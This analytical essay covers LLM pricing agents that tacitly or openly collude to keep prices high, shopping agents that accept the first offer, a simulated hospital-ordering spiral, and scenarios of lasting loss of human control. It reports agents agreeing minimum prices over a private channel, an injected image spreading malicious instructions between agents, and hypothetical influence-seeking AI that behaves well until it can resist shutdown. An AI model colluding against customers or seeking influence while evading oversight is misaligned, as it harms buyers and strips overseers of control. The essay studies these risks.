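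### The leader earns less than its followers

In Lee's experiment, all 220 Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 and all 220 Claude sellers at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which these two models almost stopped changing them. Prices in markets with Gemini started higher and usually settled higher. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices stayed at 3.00, far above the monopoly price, and each seller earned less than half of the competitive profit.

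When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. That six-cent difference gave DeepSeek an index of 0.87 and Gemini 0.59. In the later rounds, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its price in the next round only 22% of the time, so the sellers that undercut it kept their advantage. Among the three models that colluded, the one that raised the price therefore gained the least. GPT earned less than all three because its pricing was erratic.

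In Fish and colleagues' experiment, agents with the profitability instruction similarly charged more and earned less than rivals with the undercutting instruction. An owner who switched from Gemini to a rival's model to earn more could end up worse off if the high price collapsed. The Gemini seller earned 0.59, still much more than the 0.24 that sellers earned when all four used DeepSeek.

Lee's results also complicate the explanation based on price wars. Claude mentioned price wars in its notes in only 4% of cases, compared with 53% for DeepSeek. Yet the all-Claude market was the most collusive of the four single-model markets, and DeepSeek's own markets were much more competitive. High prices can apparently come from a habit of leaving a stable price alone, as well as from concern about retaliation.

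Other design differences between the two studies could affect the results. Lee's agents saw 20 past rounds instead of up to 100, and their notes were limited to 40 words. The GPT sellers' plans contained no profit calculations, only rules for staying close to rivals. A larger model with more reasoning might avoid that mistake, or the runs frozen at 3.00, but it might also collude more effectively. The ranking is therefore poor evidence about these companies' best models, and Lee doesn't expect it to last.

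### The same model can compete or hold prices high

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) changed how the agent was connected to the market. The sellers offered identical goods, so the one with the lowest price won every customer, and competition should have pushed the price almost down to cost. Most ordinary learning programs eventually reached that level, though those that learned only from their own profits often took hundreds of thousands of rounds.

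In one setup, language-model agents saw both sellers' prices from each recent round and set a new price every round, which kept prices high. In another, agents received a summary of their own past profits every 25 rounds and replied with probabilities for different prices. A simple program then used those probabilities to draw prices. When two of these agents competed, prices fell towards the competitive level. This second setup is also cheaper to run because it calls the model less often.

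When the two kinds of agent competed, the first sometimes set a high price and the second learned to charge a little less. The first then cut its price briefly to win some sales before raising it again. Both could keep their prices above cost this way without settling on one price. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor has to examine the data an agent receives and how often it acts, as well as its model and instruction.

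### Warnings, damages and new competitors

Telling agents not to collude has had mixed results. Garra found that a warning in the instruction lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. GPT-5-mini agents responded to a similar instruction in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested a ban in a different market, where two firms choose how much to sell instead of what to charge. According to Lee's summary, the ban did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did.

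Asking the model about collusion is no safer. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, the answer was no. An owner could honestly believe that answer and still end up with an agent that keeps prices high.

Garra got better results by changing what the agents earned. One test subtracted expected damages from their profits, an idea based on Joseph Harrington's work on cartels. Unlike a fixed fine, damages grow with the overcharge. In the two-seller test market, each seller earns about 0.115 more per round by charging the monopoly price instead of the competitive one, but overcharges its buyers by about 0.165. If sellers had to pay triple damages when caught, the monopoly price would stop being worthwhile once the chance of being caught exceeded about 23%.

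With expected damages, prices fell close to the competitive level, and the price gap between the two instructions was no longer statistically significant. A third seller that entered at random and competed actively lowered prices even further, below the competitive price for such a market. DeepSeek-V3.1's prices were lower than GPT-4's from the start, so these remedies had less to correct. They would also be hard to apply, because US law currently awards no damages when independent programs reach high prices without an agreement, and a regulator cannot easily supply every market with an aggressive new competitor.

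### When the agents can talk

All of these sellers could communicate only through prices. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026), three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale price, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Such messages between human sellers would be strong evidence of illegal price-fixing.

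When Anthropic removed the private channel, the agents used a public list of offers to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic also calls this collusion, but it doesn't report the price levels, and sellers of identical goods would also match prices under fierce competition. The results from the private channel are therefore much stronger evidence of collusion.

Anthropic links the behaviour to how alike its agents are. In another test, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a piece of software work. Lee's Claude sellers all opened at 2.50, which is a more direct example from pricing. But acting alike does not always help the agents. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they all chose the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward.

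Andon Labs found similar collusion in Vending-Bench, a simulation in which models run vending machines. Fish and colleagues report that those models colluded by communicating with each other, and suggest that the effect might therefore be stronger in real markets than in their own experiment, where models could not communicate. An owner can reduce the risk from communication by preventing a pricing agent from contacting competitors, but the agent could still coordinate with them through public prices.

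### From test markets to real shops

One objection to all this evidence is that laboratory markets are too simple to reveal much about deployed agents. They have a few sellers, fixed costs and customers who follow a formula. The agents were also trained on text that includes economics textbooks, so they may recognise a standard pricing problem and give the textbook answer.

Real trials don't yet resolve the objection. In Project Vend, Anthropic let Claude set prices in a small shop, but a trial with one shop cannot show how competing agents would behave. Anthropic's *Project Deal* came closer to a real market between agents. Claude models traded goods on behalf of 69 employees, and people represented by the stronger of two models got better deals, while those with the weaker one did not notice their disadvantage. Because the agents bargained over individual items, the trial provides little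 evidence about whether shops' agents would keep prices high. It suggests, however, that an owner may not notice when their agent is losing money to a rival's.

The laboratory results answer part of the objection. Fish and colleagues still found high prices when demand varied at random and when one product was better than the other. If they set one price an hour, two patient DeepSeek agents would settle in about eight days, while Q-learning would take decades. A shop could also use the same kind of agent as the experiment did, with no extra training.

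The number of sellers is a more serious limitation, since many online products have far more than five sellers. Another is the lack of a comparison with the people the agents would replace. Fish and colleagues cite a study in which managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with weaker skills undercut more and earned less. If an agent replaces a manager who already avoided price wars, customers may see little change. Customers could lose much more if thousands of small sellers who now undercut each other adopted cheap agents that kept prices high.

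## What the episodes imply for economies of AI agents

Shops are not alone in being able to hand decisions to a language model. Shoppers, suppliers and investors can too, and their agents will increasingly deal with one another. Several researchers treat the flash crash and the pricing experiments as warnings about an economy in which such dealings are common. Their argument has four premises:

1. Programs that each followed a reasonable rule have jointly produced outcomes that nobody wanted.
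2. The causes were mutual response, shared data, similar models and speed, and these are not peculiar to trading and pricing.
3. Economies of AI agents will have these features more widely.
4. The safeguards that limited harm in the past may be missing there.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe the 2010 crash as a feedback loop, in which a system's output becomes part of its own input. They argue that such loops can also occur in power grids or on battlefields, wherever agents act faster than their human overseers. They also expect many agents to run on a few underlying models and therefore to fail in the same way. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, think a vast agent economy is likely to emerge without anyone planning it. They expect it to have few barriers separating it from the ordinary economy and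 to move too fast for people to supervise in real time.

The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch reach a more drastic conclusion, that the combined effect of many systems could cause people to lose control permanently. The four premises alone are not enough to establish this.

### Cases chosen because they went wrong

Case studies of trading programs are biased towards crashes, because days when the programs ran without one are rarely written up. One well-documented case is enough to show that such crashes can happen, but the bias makes the case studies a poor guide to how often to expect them.

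Studies that cover every case in a sample are a better guide. The French shares that Bellia and colleagues studied averaged four flash crashes each in a year, but the falls were much smaller than in the 2010 flash crash. At the Swedish petrol stations that Friberg followed, margins fell after the switch to AI pricing. Small failures seem to be common and large ones rare, and some changes that worry economists turn out well for customers.

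Automation also has benefits, and the SEC's staff credited trading programs with improving markets on normal days. Suppose a buying agent saves its owner $2 on each of 500 purchases a year, and a price spiral costs the owner $1,000 once in ten years. The owner is still $9,000 better off over the decade. That conclusion changes only if the rare loss is enormous or permanent, so the case for alarm depends heavily on whether anything would limit the loss.

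### Would a better agent notice?

A language model would probably recognise that a $23 million price for a book about flies was a mistake. The two booksellers' programs could not, because their rules used only the rival's price. Perhaps the causes of such episodes are peculiar to simple programs, and capable agents will avoid them. This is a good objection for runaway prices of that kind.

The ability to recognize a wrong price helps much less in the other cases. In 2010 the firms that supplied liquidity noticed the absurd prices, but so many withdrew in response that they made the fall worse. An agent that can tell a price is wrong still can't tell when the others will return. A rent that is 1.4% too high doesn't look absurd to anyone. Lee's Gemini sellers sometimes kept prices so high that they hurt their own profits, and none corrected it. Larger models might do better, but an agent that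 can analyze a market well can also work out why a price war would cost its owner money.

Evidence from outside markets is thinner. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. The model could answer about 96% of factual questions from the original articles, but under 60% after eight rewrites. Each rewrite lost roughly 6% of what was left, which an editor checking a single version might miss. But these losses accumulate without agents responding to one another, so one program can produce them alone.

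Hammond and colleagues also cite a study in which a single doctored image could spread malicious instructions through a network of up to a million agents as they passed it on in routine exchanges. This spread required an attacker, so it isn't an emergent outcome either. Feedback between programs could plausibly cause trouble outside markets, since feedback doesn't require prices, but these two experiments are weak evidence for that.

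### Markets with agents on both sides

AI shopping agents are already spreading. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) reports that Amazon now shows its customers more than 100 million products from over 400,000 outside merchants, and that its *Buy for Me* agent can order tens of millions of them.

One could expect markets to improve as AI agents become ubiquitous. An agent shopping for a kettle could compare three hundred websites, where a person might compare three, so sellers who charged too much would quickly lose customers.

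*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested how well agents shop in a simulated market built mainly at Microsoft. Each customer's agent looked for a restaurant or a contractor that offered certain items and features, such as a dish and outdoor seating. The customers' agents could search, ask questions and pay, while the businesses' agents answered and made offers. The market came in two sizes, one with 33 customers and 99 businesses and the other with 100 customers and 300 businesses.

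A purchase that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the items, and any other purchase was worth nothing. Suppose a customer wants a meal that costs $11 on average and requires outdoor seating. An agent that pays $10 at a restaurant with outdoor seating gains $12 for the customer, while one that pays $9 at a restaurant without it loses the customer $9.

When given the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Models from the leading companies did less well with an ordinary search tool. They still beat a shopper who picks the cheapest business with the right menu without knowing its other features, so asking questions evidently helped.

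But more choice made the results worse. The table compares searches in the larger restaurant market that returned 100 businesses with those that returned three.

| Customer's agent | Fall in customers' total gain |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.4% |

Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. They accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never took the third. Bansal and colleagues found that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although the advantage was 4.5-fold for GPT-4.1 in one test.

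A business that faces such buyers gains more from a faster reply than from a lower price. If every business invests in speed, the customers' agents may never consider the cheapest offer. This emergent outcome would resemble the race among high-frequency traders, and Tomašev and colleagues expect a similar race in what they call high-frequency negotiation. The experiment shows only the incentive for a race, because nobody in the simulated market learned from earlier sales. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more willing to wait for a second offer.

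### How sellers may respond

Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University tested eight language models that shopped for coffee and had to request each piece of product information separately. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports how often the models chose the cheapest coffee by weight.

| Instruction | Inspection is free | Each inspection costs a simulated $10 |
|---|---|---|
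| Vague goal | 89% | 29% |
| Lowest price by weight | 94% | 83% |

When the goal was vague and inspection was costly, the models often didn't look up the package weight. A seller with inflated prices could therefore profit from making weights hard to find, though no seller in the test was trying to. A precise instruction restored most of the buyers' protection.

*Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) adds sellers who choose their tactics. Two sellers of a subscription each set a markup and pick one of three ways to present their fees to an AI buyer. If every combination of seller choices is equally likely, consumers do best when the buyer has a calculator. But sellers favour the combinations that earn them most, and consumers then gain at least 32.92 with the calculator and at least 53.06 with a disclosure condition. Because these are minimums, consumers might not be worse off with the calculator.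 The results do show that a tool's success against fixed prices is a poor guide to its success once sellers respond.

Even an agent that ranks products perfectly can raise prices. In Guo and colleagues' theoretical model, an AI assistant shows each shopper the two products that suit them best out of three. The mid-quality product appears beside a better one for shoppers who will pay for quality and beside a cheaper one for thrifty shoppers, but its seller charges everyone the same price. Suppose 100 shoppers would buy it at $50, and a cut to $40 would attract another 20, all thrifty. Revenue would fall from $5,000 to $4,800, so the seller keeps the price at $50 and stops competing for thrifty shoppers.

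The assistant can raise or lower prices overall, depending on what the website sold before. If the website sold only the best and worst products, the assistant introduces a close rival to both, and their prices fall. If it sold the best and the middling ones, both prices can rise without any collusion between sellers.

Agents may also change what buyers learn from each other. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) models a market that pools feedback from buyers' inspections and purchases. If agents inspect little and buy the first acceptable product, later buyers will have less information about the other products.

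Buyers' agents can therefore increase competition, but only if they take the time to compare offers and have clear instructions. Even then, they may not end tacit collusion. In Johnson and colleagues' simulations, steering every buyer to the cheaper of two sellers lowered prices only modestly.

### A shortage without an exchange

The harm in the earlier episodes was short, reversible or at least measurable. The E-mini began to recover after the single exchange that ran its whole market briefly paused trading. The share exchanges had the authority to cancel the most extreme trades, and they did. Economists could estimate the extra rent because they had detailed records of prices and rents. These outcomes are some reason to expect that future failures will be bearable too, but an agent economy might have no single exchange, no one with the authority to cancel trades and no detailed records.

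An invented case shows the difference. Ten hospitals each need 100 boxes of a medicine in every round of ordering, and a factory fault cuts total supply from 1,000 boxes to 800. The suppliers share out what they have in proportion to the orders. If suppliers filled only part of a hospital's last order, its buying agent orders enough to get 100 boxes at the same fill rate. The suppliers' agents raise the price by 5% after any round in which orders exceed supply.

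| Round | Total boxes ordered | Share of each order filled | Boxes per hospital | Price per box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 80% | 80 | $100 |
| 2 | 1,250 | 64% | 80 | $105 |
| 3 | 1,563 | 51% | 80 | $110 |
| 6 | 3,052 | 26% | 80 | $128 |
| 11 | 9,313 | 9% | 80 | $163 |

Orders grow by 25% a round because the hospitals need 1.25 times what the factory can supply. As with the fly book's price, any multiplier above 1 makes them grow exponentially. The price rises by 63%, though nobody receives an extra box.

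This outcome meets all three tests for emergence. Nobody designed it, and each agent's rule makes sense for its hospital. It also requires more than one such agent, because a single one among nine hospitals that always order 100 boxes would settle at ordering about 129 and receive the full 100 it needs.

Suppose the factory recovers and supplies 1,000 boxes again. Every hospital receives the 100 boxes it needs, but suppliers filled only 11% of each agent's last order, so each agent repeats that order and the suppliers' agents keep raising the price. A more capable agent might work out that everyone is exaggerating, but it would still have to exaggerate as much as the others to get its share.

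### Who could halt it, undo it or pay for it

Whether anyone can halt the spiral depends on who governs the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three situations. If one health service runs all the agents, it can change their rules. If the hospitals and suppliers use a shared marketplace, its operator can cap each order at 100 boxes. If the agents deal with each other over the open internet, nobody has authority over them all, so a remedy requires collective action or public infrastructure.

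No hospital can end the spiral alone. If one goes back to ordering 100 boxes by hand, the other nine hospitals' orders still grow by at least 12.5% a round, and the first hospital's share shrinks towards zero. Orders stop growing only if three hospitals do this. Each of those three then ends up with about 33 boxes, while the other seven get 100 each, so every hospital has a reason to wait for others to do it. Critch makes a similar point about whole economies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). If competition drives a harmful process, shutting down one company may not stop it, because others can take over its part.

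Reversing the trades would be harder than it was for the share exchanges in 2010. A supplier could refund part of the price, but patients will already have used the medicine. The supplier may also have spent the money on ingredients that its own agent bought at inflated prices, so a refund could pass the loss to another firm.

Tomašev and colleagues propose automated overseers that monitor transactions and flag suspicious ones. Other automated systems could place temporary holds and gather evidence, and human experts would decide the hardest cases. Tamper-proof records would let investigators trace the cause. In the shortage, though, no single order is suspicious. An overseer would need data on all ten hospitals' orders to detect the spiral, and a hold on medicine deliveries could do more damage than the high price. If the overseers ran on the same few models as the agents, they might miss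 the same problems as the agents.

It is also unclear who would be liable. Courts may look first to the people who use the agents. In August 2026 a US appeals court ruled on a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop for its users. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Manchon, 2026) quotes the court as writing that "it is the user who 'accesses' Amazon's computers". But the ruling concerned permission to enter a website, not damage that many users cause together. Manchon uses the term "functional innocence" for cases inside companies where responsibility disappears across a chain of decisions that were each defensible. Each of the ten hospitals could similarly argue that its own decision was defensible.

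Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the law could treat a coordinated group of agents as a single accountable body, much as it treats a company. This might work for a team of agents on one contract, but it suits the hospitals poorly because they compete for the same boxes, never formed a group and have no common fund to pay from. Where a marketplace exists, it would be more practical to hold its operator responsible for basic protections such as order limits.

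### From market failure to lasting loss of control

A spiral like this could cost a lot of money, and patients could die if it delayed treatment. But the hospitals would still be in charge, because they could switch off their agents, telephone the suppliers or ask the government to ration the medicine. Christiano and Critch describe situations in which people can no longer do such things.

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how people could gradually lose their influence over the future. They give AI systems goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime, instead of the goals they care about, such as preventing crime. At first they notice when the two diverge and correct the system. As the economy becomes more complex, they need AI to make the corrections too, and that AI also works towards something measurable. There may be no moment at which everyone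 agrees that things have gone wrong.

Christiano also describes a sudden route, in which some AI systems come to seek influence for its own sake but behave well while that is useful to them. Eventually society depends on so much automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. A war or a cyberattack might then set off a cascade of failures that leaves the influence-seeking systems in control.

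Critch puts more weight on competition. In his story of a "production web", companies automate their management because they would otherwise fall behind. They trade more and more with each other, too quickly for regulators to follow, and countries with strict rules loosen them or lose business. Customers enjoy cheap goods for years. By the time people realise that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down.

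The hospital shortage would need several further steps to become anything like this:

- Agents would have to run most of what people depend on, with too few people left who could take over.
- The agents' goals would have to diverge from what people want, and attempts to correct them would have to fail.
- Competition would have to punish any company or country that slowed down.
- People who still wanted to stop the agents would have to be unable to, because the agents resisted or because a shutdown would cut off food, power or medicine.

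The earlier episodes partly support some of these steps. The decline of the exchange-floor specialists shows that competition can push people out of a market. But no trading or pricing program in these cases resisted its owner, and somebody could always reset a price, halt an exchange or take a shop offline.

Competition alone also doesn't explain why companies would turn against their owners. A company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could be as automated and efficient as any other, and would use its profits as they wished. For competition to take control away from people, faithful AI would have to be slower or more expensive than the alternatives, or owners would have to be unable to tell which systems were faithful. Whether either is true depends on how well developers can train and check individual systems, and market crashes and high rents provide very little evidence about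 that.

The shortage spiral could happen even with faithful agents, since all ten buying agents did exactly what their hospitals wanted. But the hospitals would all want the spiral to end, and they could still ask a regulator to cap orders.

People often act only after a clear warning, as US regulators did when they introduced price bands after the 2010 crash. Christiano argues that if people become good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that shows them how much they depend on the system. Agents that kept prices a few per cent too high might provide no warning at all.
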